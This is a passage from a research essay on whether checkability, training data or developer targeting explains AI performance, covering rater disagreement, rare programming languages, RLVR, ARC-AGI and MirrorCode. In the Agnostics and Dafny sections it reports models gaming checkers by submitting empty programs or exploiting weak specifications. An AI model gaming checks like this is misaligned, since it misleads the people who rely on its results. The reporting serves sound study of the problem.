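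Another source of observed performance is *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. It covers far fewer occupations, and *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that its tasks are also well defined and fairly self-contained.

### The study that nobody has done

The next step would be to combine observed success with separate ratings of all four candidate predictors. Researchers could take the four-predictor regression introduced earlier, use workers' acceptance of an answer as the outcome, and add task length and an intercept for each AI model. Nobody appears to have published such a study as of early December 2026. The closest may be *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which scores O\*NET tasks separately on AI capability and on the share of each task that consists of carrying out work rather than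 evaluating it. But the capability scores are a language model's estimates, so the study can't show what predicts actual success.

The data from Mertens and colleagues would suit this purpose because people graded the answers, so the sample includes tasks that no program could check, which benchmarks usually leave out. The sample is also large enough to tolerate considerable collinearity. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, and verifiability has a variance inflation factor of 10, then with 6,648 independent tasks the standard error for a one-standard-deviation difference in verifiability would be about 1.4 points. Similarities between tasks in the same occupation would increase the standard error, but an effect of 5 points might still be detectable.

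Getting good ratings would be harder. Raters should see the scenarios, because these may be easier to check than the O\*NET tasks they came from. Researchers should measure data abundance by counting documents where possible. A language model's ratings of developer targeting would only be guesses, so researchers would need outside evidence, such as job advertisements seeking experts to write training tasks.

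### When AI raters disagree

The choice of language model can change the ratings a great deal. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues used. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. In one analysis of counties, the estimated effect of AI changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, depending on which model rated the tasks.

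Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found that models agree much better on order than on level. They had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The correlations between any two models' rankings of British jobs were between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%. They therefore use ranks and repeat each analysis with every rater. They also calculate a combined estimate whose standard error includes the disagreement, using a method that Rubin developed for missing data. With $k$ raters, its standard formula is

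$$\text{total variance}=\bar{W}+\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\Big)B$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average sampling variance and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between raters. Suppose each of nine raters gives a slope with a standard error of 2 points, and the nine slopes have a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is $4+\frac{10}{9}\times9=14$, so the combined standard error is 3.7.

The RL Feasibility Index is more consistent. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their ratings with two other models, and the scores for individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. Consistency may be lower for administrative and clerical work, though. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), AI raters disagreed most about the exposure of those tasks, and clerical jobs score among the highest on the RL Feasibility Index.

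Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the raters share. Henseke and colleagues write a model's rating of item $c$ as

$$G_c(r)=G_c^*+b_c+\delta_c(r)+u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^*$ is the true value, $\delta_c(r)$ is the systematic error of rater $r$, $u_c(r)$ is noise, and $b_c$ is an error common to every rater. Adding raters averages out the noise and some of the individual errors, but does not reduce $b_c$. One such common error is rating tasks as easy to check because AI does them well.

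Researchers could detect this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) recommends annotators with experience in the occupations concerned. They would need to rate the tasks before seeing any AI output, or the quality of the output might influence their ratings too.

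## Programming languages with little data and the same tests

Programming languages allow a comparison that doesn't rely on anyone's ratings. Suppose a model has to write a program that counts the prime numbers up to a given limit, first in Python and then in a rare language. The algorithm, test inputs and expected outputs are the same in both languages, so verifiability stays fixed while the amount of training data varies. Researchers can estimate that amount by counting public code.

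### Nine languages, one set of problems

*MultiPL-E* (2022) describes a system that translates coding problems and their tests from Python into 18 other languages, which made such comparisons practical. OpenAI's Codex model scored at least as well in several of these languages as in Python, so less public code did not always mean worse performance.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) extended the comparison to Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages so new that the models had seen almost no code in them. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed every test on 227 hard problems. Both models are well behind current ones, so the pattern in the results matters more than the exact percentages.

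| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

Languages with more repositories tend to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for o3-mini. But the scores don't rise in proportion to the amount of code. Python has about 265 times as many repositories as Julia, but o3-mini scores only 16 points higher on it. Between Racket and Gleam, o3-mini's score falls from 52% to almost zero. The drop in training data between those two is larger than the table shows, because only 560 Gleam repositories existed before March 2024. More code seems to add little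 beyond some modest amount, though nine languages are too few to determine that amount.

The errors also point to a lack of data. Roughly two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, while the share in the other languages except Java was typically below 10%. GPT-4o could solve most of the problems in Python, so it could often find a suitable algorithm but not write it in valid Gleam or MoonBit.

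The amount of public code does not fully explain performance, however. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, but models did better in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Giagnorio and colleagues made. The exception was o3-mini, which scored 11 points higher in R on the hard problems. The researchers suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python.

### Languages that hardly anyone uses

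Some programmers design languages to be strange. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing them, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. These languages have little data, and companies have little reason to train models on them, so developer targeting is also low.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five languages with little training data. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best score in any of the other five languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. The prompts included the language's documentation, and adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

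Within this group, scores don't follow the amount of public code. GitHub has 2,028 repositories tagged with Brainfuck, 125 with Whitespace and 86 with Befunge-98, but the best scores were 6.2%, 0% and 11.2% respectively. Sharma and Chopra argue that models mostly make syntax errors in the scarcest languages and logic errors in the less scarce ones. However, they put Whitespace in the scarcer group and Befunge-98 in the other, although by their own counts Whitespace has more repositories. The type of error may depend more on how easy it is to break each language's grammar.

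These languages are also harder to write in. Sharma and Chopra reply that models can solve olympiad mathematics and discover new algorithms, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. But the ability to solve hard problems doesn't show that Brainfuck is as easy to write as Python. One correct Brainfuck program in a later study was 24,500 bytes long. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper causal test would require inventing a language with syntax of matched complexity and varying models' exposure to it during training.

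The later study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested the models as agents that could edit files, run programs without limit, and submit each answer up to three times. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across four of the languages and solved all 80 problems in Whitespace, where it had previously solved none. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, and Kimi K2.5 11.3%, even though all six agents tested score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

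The best agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers banned these generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Generators in JavaScript or Rust preserved most of the benefit, so the benefit came from having a familiar language available. An agent that can use Python can draw on its Python training data when working in any other language, so a high score in Brainfuck is poor evidence that the amount of training data doesn't matter.

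Written advice explaining the trick had little effect on weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 when it also had a library of working Python helper functions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 problems to 8 with the advice and 53 with the library. The library contained no solutions to the test problems.

### Other differences between languages

Popular languages also tend to have better tools and error messages, and to get more attention from AI companies. *VERIRL* (Teng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, has no standard set-up for simulating a design. Its tests are also hard to write because many parts of a chip operate at once and timing matters. Comparing Python with Verilog would therefore vary verifiability as well as the amount of data.

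Most of these differences probably make the effect of data look larger than it is, but similarity between languages makes it look smaller. MoonBit resembles Rust, so a model can finish a simple MoonBit function, such as one that calculates the volume of a cube, without having learned MoonBit. On an easier set of problems that included this one, GPT-4o scored 17% in MoonBit and 20% in Gleam. A language unlike any that is common in the training data would show a larger effect of missing data.

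Gleam and MoonBit are better evidence than Brainfuck because they have the ordinary features of modern languages. But the number of repositories is a proxy for everything that comes with popularity, so the correlations above measure the combined effect.

Experiments on common and rare versions of a task avoid some of these problems. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked models to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The two calculations are about equally hard, so familiarity probably explains the difference. The cipher comparison isolates familiarity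 slightly less well, because a model can't get the direction wrong with a shift of 13, which gives the same result either way.

The same researchers tested o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. It improved most over earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate on the common versions and used fewer reasoning tokens for them. Training for reasoning may therefore reduce a model's dependence on familiar tasks without removing it, although o1 also differed from earlier models in other ways.

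### Adding documentation or data

Researchers can remove the differences between languages by using one language and changing what the model knows about it. FORM, which particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions, is a good candidate because hardly any FORM code appears in training data. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 756 billion parameters. Without documentation, the models wrote no valid programs for 100 open-ended tasks, and the four models tested on 44 tutorial exercises wrote none for those.

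The models did have some relevant knowledge. On a third set, whose tasks are closer to general symbolic programming, three of the largest models solved between seven and nine of the 22 tasks that had a definite answer.

Chargeishvili then put the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in the prompt. Depending on the model, between 8% and 65% of the programs for the 100 open-ended tasks now ran. GLM-5.3, the best model on the third set, went from seven correct answers to 13. But on the open-ended tasks with a checkable result, no model with the guide matched the reference answer more than 5.6% of the time. This understates the models' ability because many of the instructions didn't fully specify the calculation. On a separate set of 664 fully specified tasks, GLM-5.2 got 75.5% right with the guide.

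Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, solved none of the 664 tasks at first, but solved 97.7% without the guide after fine-tuning on 4,633 FORM examples. The tests, the language and its tools were the same before and after, so the training examples must have caused the improvement. It is less certain that the model would improve as much on real FORM work, because Chargeishvili built both the tests and the training examples. The fine-tuned model solved only 14.6% of the 41 tutorial exercises with a checkable answer.

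Giagnorio and colleagues found a similar effect in Gleam and MoonBit. Adding five relevant code examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on easy Gleam problems from 7.6% to 15.5%. On the hard problems, Qwen models that could follow instructions initially scored below 1%. The researchers gave Qwen models further pretraining on about 28 million tokens (words or word fragments) of Gleam or 14 million of MoonBit, including documentation, and scores reached about 15%. They then restored the models' ability to follow instructions by adding the parameter changes from an existing instruction-trained version, which raised scores above 25%.

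The FORM result doesn't separate the effect of data from that of verifiability, though. Another language model wrote the example programs, and only those that ran successfully in FORM entered the training set. Without a checker, the 4,633 examples would have been less reliable and might have helped less.

### Why a checker needs some early successes

Verifiability also depends on data in the other direction. The usual form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model nothing when all its attempts at a question get the same score. Suppose each of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^K$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so a group contains both successes and failures with probability

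$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

The table shows the results for groups of eight and 32.

| Success rate, $p$ | Useful groups, $K=8$ | Useful groups, $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 27.5% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts contains a success the model can learn from. Even a perfect checker is therefore nearly useless until the model has learned enough from other data to succeed more often. The formula assumes pass-or-fail rewards. With partial credit, the model can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as the scores differ.

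*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi et al., 2025) tested RLVR in five languages with relatively little data. Its checker tests only what a program prints for a given input, so it works for any language once someone specifies how to install and run that language. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models separately for each language on 5,369 competitive programming problems, with 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed every test. They had tried partial credit, but models tended to exploit it, for example by submitting empty programs that ran without errors.

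The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on a separate set of contest problems. The last column gives the score of a larger model without this training.

| Language | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% | 22% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% | 1% |
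| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% | 2% |

The training roughly doubled most scores that started near 10%, but the models still failed at least three-quarters of the time in every language. On the easier MultiPL-E problems, the 8B model improved by five to eight points, reaching 68% in Lua, 61% in Julia and 52% in R.

The Fortran results show that a model can start learning from very few successes. The 4B model initially solved the training problems in only 0.09% of its attempts. By the formula, at most 2.8% of its groups, or about 150 of the 5,369, would have contained a success at that rate. Those few successes made later ones more likely, and the success rate over all of training was 6.64%, about 70 times as high. For Fortran and OCaml, the researchers had helped the model get started by adding advice to the training prompt. OpenAI's o3 wrote the advice after reading some faulty programs. The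 researchers left it out of the final test, so the trained model must have learned the language well enough not to need it.

The models learned syntax, among other things, from the checker. The share of OCaml programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because these errors are easier to see once the simpler mistakes are gone. The models learned without human-written solutions in the new language, although they already knew something about programming from other languages.

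The 4B model gained 15 points in Fortran and five in R, even though Fortran makes up a smaller share of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code (0.07%, compared with 0.35% for R). More data may help mainly by getting the model past the stage at which it almost always fails. Two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve when trained on the same problems, possibly because the problems were too hard for them. That explanation would fit the formula, but another 3B model did improve, so size isn't the only factor.

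Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried replacing the checker with data. Fine-tuning the 4B model on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score to only 3%, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. This is a weak test of what good data could do, because Sonnet 4 solved only 12% of the contest problems in Fortran, so many of its solutions were probably wrong.

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) combined the two methods. Qwen3-8B wrote programs in Julia or Ballerina, a language for connecting online services, and revised them after seeing compiler errors or a failed test. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the programs that passed all the tests, so that it would make fewer syntax errors. They then started reinforcement learning, in which they gave partial credit but ignored any group where no attempt earned full marks.

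In Julia, the model gained 30.2 points on the contest problems and scored 14.2 points above the previous best result. In Ballerina, for which it had almost no pretraining data, its score on MultiPL-E rose from about 4% to 49.7%. The researchers found that stable training required both the fine-tuning and rewards based on running the code. In this method, the checker produces the data that later makes the checker more useful, so nobody can separate the checker's contribution to the improvement from the data's.

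### Formal proof

Formal proof languages have exact checking but little human-written material. In Dafny, a programmer formally states what a program should do, and software checks that the program does this for every possible input. Lean checks each step of a mathematical proof and can also verify programs.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used RLVR to train open models in Dafny. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program can pass by returning an empty list. Tan removed tasks vulnerable to this and let the model revise its work after reading the checker's messages. On the cleaned tasks, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

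An exact checker is therefore only as good as the statement it checks. Writing such statements is slow. Tan notes that a team of mathematicians spent a month translating one theorem into Lean before proving it.

Results in Lean have been far more impressive, despite the shortage of human-written Lean. Tan reports that the AI system Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level mathematics problems. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades.

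But the contrast with Dafny could have several causes. Tan trained open models for a master's thesis, while companies such as Google DeepMind and Harmonic built leading Lean systems. Proving a theorem is also a different task from writing a verified program. Finally, models had more Lean data to learn from. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains hundreds of thousands of theorems, whereas Tan describes the body of verified software as orders of magnitude smaller than libraries of mathematical proofs.

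AI developers have also targeted Lean for years. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Such developers often train on their models' own verified proofs, so some of their Lean data exists only because they chose to work on Lean. They could do the same with Dafny's checker, but they have put much less effort into Dafny.

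## Checkable tasks that developers did not target

Neglected tasks with exact checkers, such as programming in Dafny, provide a test of the verifiability explanation. If a reliable check were enough for good performance, models would do well on every task that has one, even those no company had worked on.

The result depends on which version of the explanation we test. Wei's law says that checkable tasks are easy to train AI for. It is easy to slide from there to a stronger claim, that models are already good at checkable tasks. A regression with a product term separates the two:

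$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_V V+\beta_T T+\beta_{VT}VT$$

Here $V$ is 1 for checkable tasks and $T$ is 1 for targeted ones. Among untargeted tasks $T$ is zero, so checkability changes the success rate by $\beta_V$ alone, and these tasks can test only the stronger claim. Wei's law is mostly about $\beta_{VT}$, the extra gain from targeting a task when it is checkable. Suppose models solve 10% of untargeted tasks whether or not the tasks are checkable, and targeting raises this to 80% on checkable tasks and 25% on the others. Then $\beta_V$ is zero and $\beta_{VT}$ is 55 points, so the stronger claim is false and Wei's law is true.

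### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The best-known candidates for such a test are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and five minutes on one from the second. The third version consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A program can check exactly whether a finished grid is correct or a game has been won.

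The table gives an early score and a recent one for each version. The early scores for the first two versions come from the winners of open competitions, who built systems specifically for the puzzles. The other scores come from general-purpose models.

| Version | Launched | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 winner) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 winner) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
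| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

ARC-AGI-1 counts against the stronger claim. Answers to its puzzles could be checked exactly from the start, but language models made little progress on them between 2019 and 2024, while improving on most benchmarks as companies trained them on more data. Scores rose sharply only when OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, arrived. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026.

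ARC-AGI-3 started even lower, and its scoring formula shows how low. If a typical successful player needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S=\min\big(1.15,\;h/a\big)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model would get the best launch score, 0.5%, by finishing the first level of every game in about 3.7 times as many moves as a person and finishing no others.

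These low scores show that an exact check isn't enough for good performance, but not that checkability has no effect without targeting, because the designers were looking for tasks that people can do and AI can't. The designers also avoided resemblance to existing games, so the models lacked relevant data as well as targeted training. Estimating $\beta_V$ would require uncheckable tasks that were just as unfamiliar and chosen in the same way.

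The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 lasted a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A common failure in their 160 recorded attempts was understanding what a move did but misunderstanding how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

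### Did developers train on the puzzles?

The rise supports Wei's law if developers targeted the games, and suggests a more general improvement if they didn't. Developers don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders have to infer targeting from indirect signs.

ARC Prize believes that companies' training data came to cover the first two versions thoroughly, "either incidentally or intentionally". A company could do this by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, keeping the solutions that pass a check, training on the reasoning behind them, and repeating the process. This could produce millions of examples, enough that a supposedly new puzzle would closely resemble one the model had practiced on. The method works only because a program can check the answers, so here too, being checkable would have led developers to target the tasks.

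ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colors, yet the model's reasoning used "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6, which is the color code in ARC puzzles. Google's training data must therefore have included ARC material. But the public puzzles and much discussion of them had been online for years, so the model could have learned the code in ordinary pretraining, without anyone at Google intending to raise its ARC score.

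For the third version, ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones. This makes it hard to train on the test itself, but a company can still build its own games in the same style and train on them. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and wants its official leaderboard to discount it, although ARC Prize can't see what a model trained on. Its report on Astra gives no information about whether OpenAI used similar games.

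Secrecy protects a benchmark even less when its designers describe the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an appendix to the HCAST paper gives the topic of every task.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose after its launch, either because companies started training on such games or because their models were improving generally, as they did at many other things during those months. A difference-in-differences design could help separate these explanations. Researchers would write two sets of equally hard games, publicize one and keep the existence of the other secret. If scores rose from 1% to 60% on the publicized set and from 1% to 40% on the secret one, publicity would account for 20 points of the increase.

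Even then, training on the famous games might also help with the secret ones, in which case 20 points would be too low an estimate. The secret set would also not stay secret for long, because researchers normally have to send the games through a company's servers to test its commercial model. ARC Prize accepts a small risk of leaks when it does this with 55 of its private games.

### What better memory does to the same score

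A game can have an exact check and still measure something other than the skill its designers intended. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 after beating the video game Pokémon FireRed and proving a long-standing conjecture in mathematics. A computer can check progress in both games, so checkability can't explain the difference, but data might. Players have written complete walkthroughs of FireRed, and its characters tell the player where to go next, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has neither. Chess has an even larger written record, which is why Karpathy's story about GPT-4 concerns data rather than rules.

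OpenAI blamed memory settings for GPT-5.6's previous, lower scores on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the scores tripled when the model could retain its earlier reasoning between moves and compress a long history to make it fit. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had finished more than the first.

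ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allows a more systematic comparison of two set-ups. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry from one turn to the next, while in the other it uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
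| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each row compares results for the same model at the same effort setting on the same private games, so the gap of 36 to 80 points must come almost entirely from how the model keeps track of what it has done. With these features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the same kind of set-up.

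The standard scores therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of how well models handle untargeted, checkable tasks. Memory was part of what held the models back, but it can't fully explain the early failures, since Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up even without any reasoning effort, far above the launch models.

Astra may also have benefited from developers targeting a different skill, programming. It kept notes in a compact, code-like shorthand that it made up for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The agents that wrote Python to generate Brainfuck did something similar. A model that can turn an unfamiliar game into a programming problem benefits from developers' work on programming, even if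 they never considered the game.

### When somebody does target a puzzle

Everyone who enters a competition is openly trying to raise the score, so there is no uncertainty about targeting. The best score in the 2024 ARC-AGI-1 competition was 53.5%, achieved with the help of test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%, combining test-time training with generated practice puzzles in a model of only 4 billion parameters. Faisal reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, all with systems that can run offline. The best general models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and about nine months later another team won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

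These results are good evidence that targeted effort can bring fast gains on a checkable task ($V = 1$). Some of the gain between 2025 and 2026 must be due to better models and methods that the entrants did not develop for ARC. The results also don't measure $\beta_{VT}$, because there has been no matching competition for uncheckable puzzles to show how much smaller the gain would have been without an exact check.

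Training on generated puzzles is a more general version of the same approach. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 programs, each of which generates one kind of puzzle and checks the answers. The subjects include logic, graph theory, geometry and common games. The programs can generate a practically unlimited number of puzzles, and the user can make them as hard as necessary. Leading models struggled on the hard settings, but this adds only weak evidence that checkability isn't enough, because users can raise the difficulty until every model fails.

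Adjustable difficulty is more useful for training, which needs puzzles that the model solves only some of the time. A fixed collection runs out of these as the model improves, whereas a generator can keep producing harder ones. Stojanovski and colleagues found their puzzles effective for training as well as testing. *TRON* (2026) applies the idea to puzzles with images. It cites several text-based systems, including SynLogic and Enigmata, as evidence that generated puzzles provide a useful training signal beyond that of fixed sets of mathematics problems.

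*RLVE* (2025) describes a collection of 400 such environments and explains that they are meant to teach a language model habits it could use elsewhere, such as dividing up a problem, checking its own work and going back after a mistake. This is why the model is made to sort a list by hand, even though a sorting program would do it better and with far less compute.

This weakens the assumption that developers don't target puzzles because nobody would pay for the answers. A company that wants to improve general reasoning has a reason to train on any puzzle with a checker, and since 2025 it has been able to download hundreds of puzzle generators. Even if a puzzle seems neglected, the training set may contain very similar ones. For the same reason, a new benchmark of logic puzzles is most informative in the first few months after release, and only if no public generator makes anything similar.

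Software that helps a model with one puzzle doesn't always help with another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build supporting software, or harnesses, around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and then tried such software on the rest of the public set. The results varied widely. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three, so the example looks more like inconsistent transfer than none, although ARC Prize takes it as proof that harness performance doesn't carry over to unseen games. The first result also shows that the model could already read the grid and choose legal moves. It lacked a strategy, and its launch score of zero didn't predict how well it would do once people supplied one.

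The highest scores on the public games mean even less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system that scored 100% on these games in July 2026, but a program that replays a human player's moves also scores 100%.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Puzzles are useful for this test because they have so little commercial value. Recreating an existing program is a more practical task, and every output can be checked against the original's. In 2026, hobbyists used AI to reconstruct the source code of old video games and compared the results with the originals. Probably few companies set out to train their models for this hobby, but companies have trained them heavily to write and debug code, so the hobby is untargeted only in the narrowest sense.

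AI has done unexpectedly well on large jobs of this type. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, whose author works at METR, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler or ported a giant game. These jobs all have very precise specifications and would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work wasn't perfect, but they did better than their measured time horizons suggested.

MirrorCode, where models rebuild programs without seeing the source code, measures this ability under controlled conditions. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page describes 25 target programs, from Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent can run the original program any number of times and see its output, but can't use the internet. It also gets the documentation, some example tests, and a tool that scores its work on those tests without ending the session. The finished program must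 then pass all of Epoch AI's hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen. An agent therefore can't succeed by storing a table of known answers. Its program also can't call the original to do the work, because scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't have the original.

One of the targets, gotree, is a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI treats as close enough. Another attempt, on one of the largest programs, ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

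METR, which helped develop MirrorCode, has noticed that agents do better on it than on METR's own time-horizon tasks. METR suggests this may be because MirrorCode provides a precise specification that the agent can check, or because AI companies are already training on similar tasks. Both could be true.

MirrorCode and METR's tasks are both scored automatically, and METR designs its tasks to be well specified, so the first explanation must be about what the agent can find out while it works. In MirrorCode, the agent can settle any doubt about what the program should do by running the original, which few METR tasks allow to the same extent.

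The second explanation is plausible because these tasks are easy to make. A company could take any open-source program, run it on many inputs, and use the recorded outputs as an automatic test, without writing a specification or grading anything by hand. If companies have done this, they trained on these tasks partly because the outputs can be checked exactly.

A third possibility is that MirrorCode's programs are easier to divide up than METR's tasks. METR tries to choose tasks that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. Gotree has more than 40 commands, averaging about 400 lines each, and an agent can probably rebuild many of them one at a time. It would still have to design the program's overall structure, but the work is much like the relay of short-term workers that the commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagined.

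Researchers could test the first explanation by giving some agents the documentation and examples but no access to the original program, and grading all agents with the same hidden tests. The drop in success without access would measure how much looking up the right answer helps. The programs would need complete documentation, or the agents without access would fail on details they could not have guessed. If success hardly fell, the remaining explanations would be training on similar tasks and how easily the work divides into parts. Separating those two would require knowing what the companies had trained their models on.

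## Gains from reinforcement learning, domain by domain

Outsiders seldom know which tasks developers trained a model on, but some developers publish the model's scores from before and after reinforcement learning. If the training works because a program can check the answers, scores should rise more in domains where such checking is possible.

Difference-in-differences puts a number on this. Let $C$ be a domain where training can use a reliable check and $U$ a domain where it can't. The estimate is

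$$\hat\delta=\big(Y_{C,\text{after}}-Y_{C,\text{before}}\big)-\big(Y_{U,\text{after}}-Y_{U,\text{before}}\big)$$

Subtracting the earlier scores removes whatever made one domain harder to begin with. Subtracting the change in $U$ removes any improvement that the two domains share, such as learning to finish an answer instead of rambling. The result measures the effect of the check only under three assumptions:

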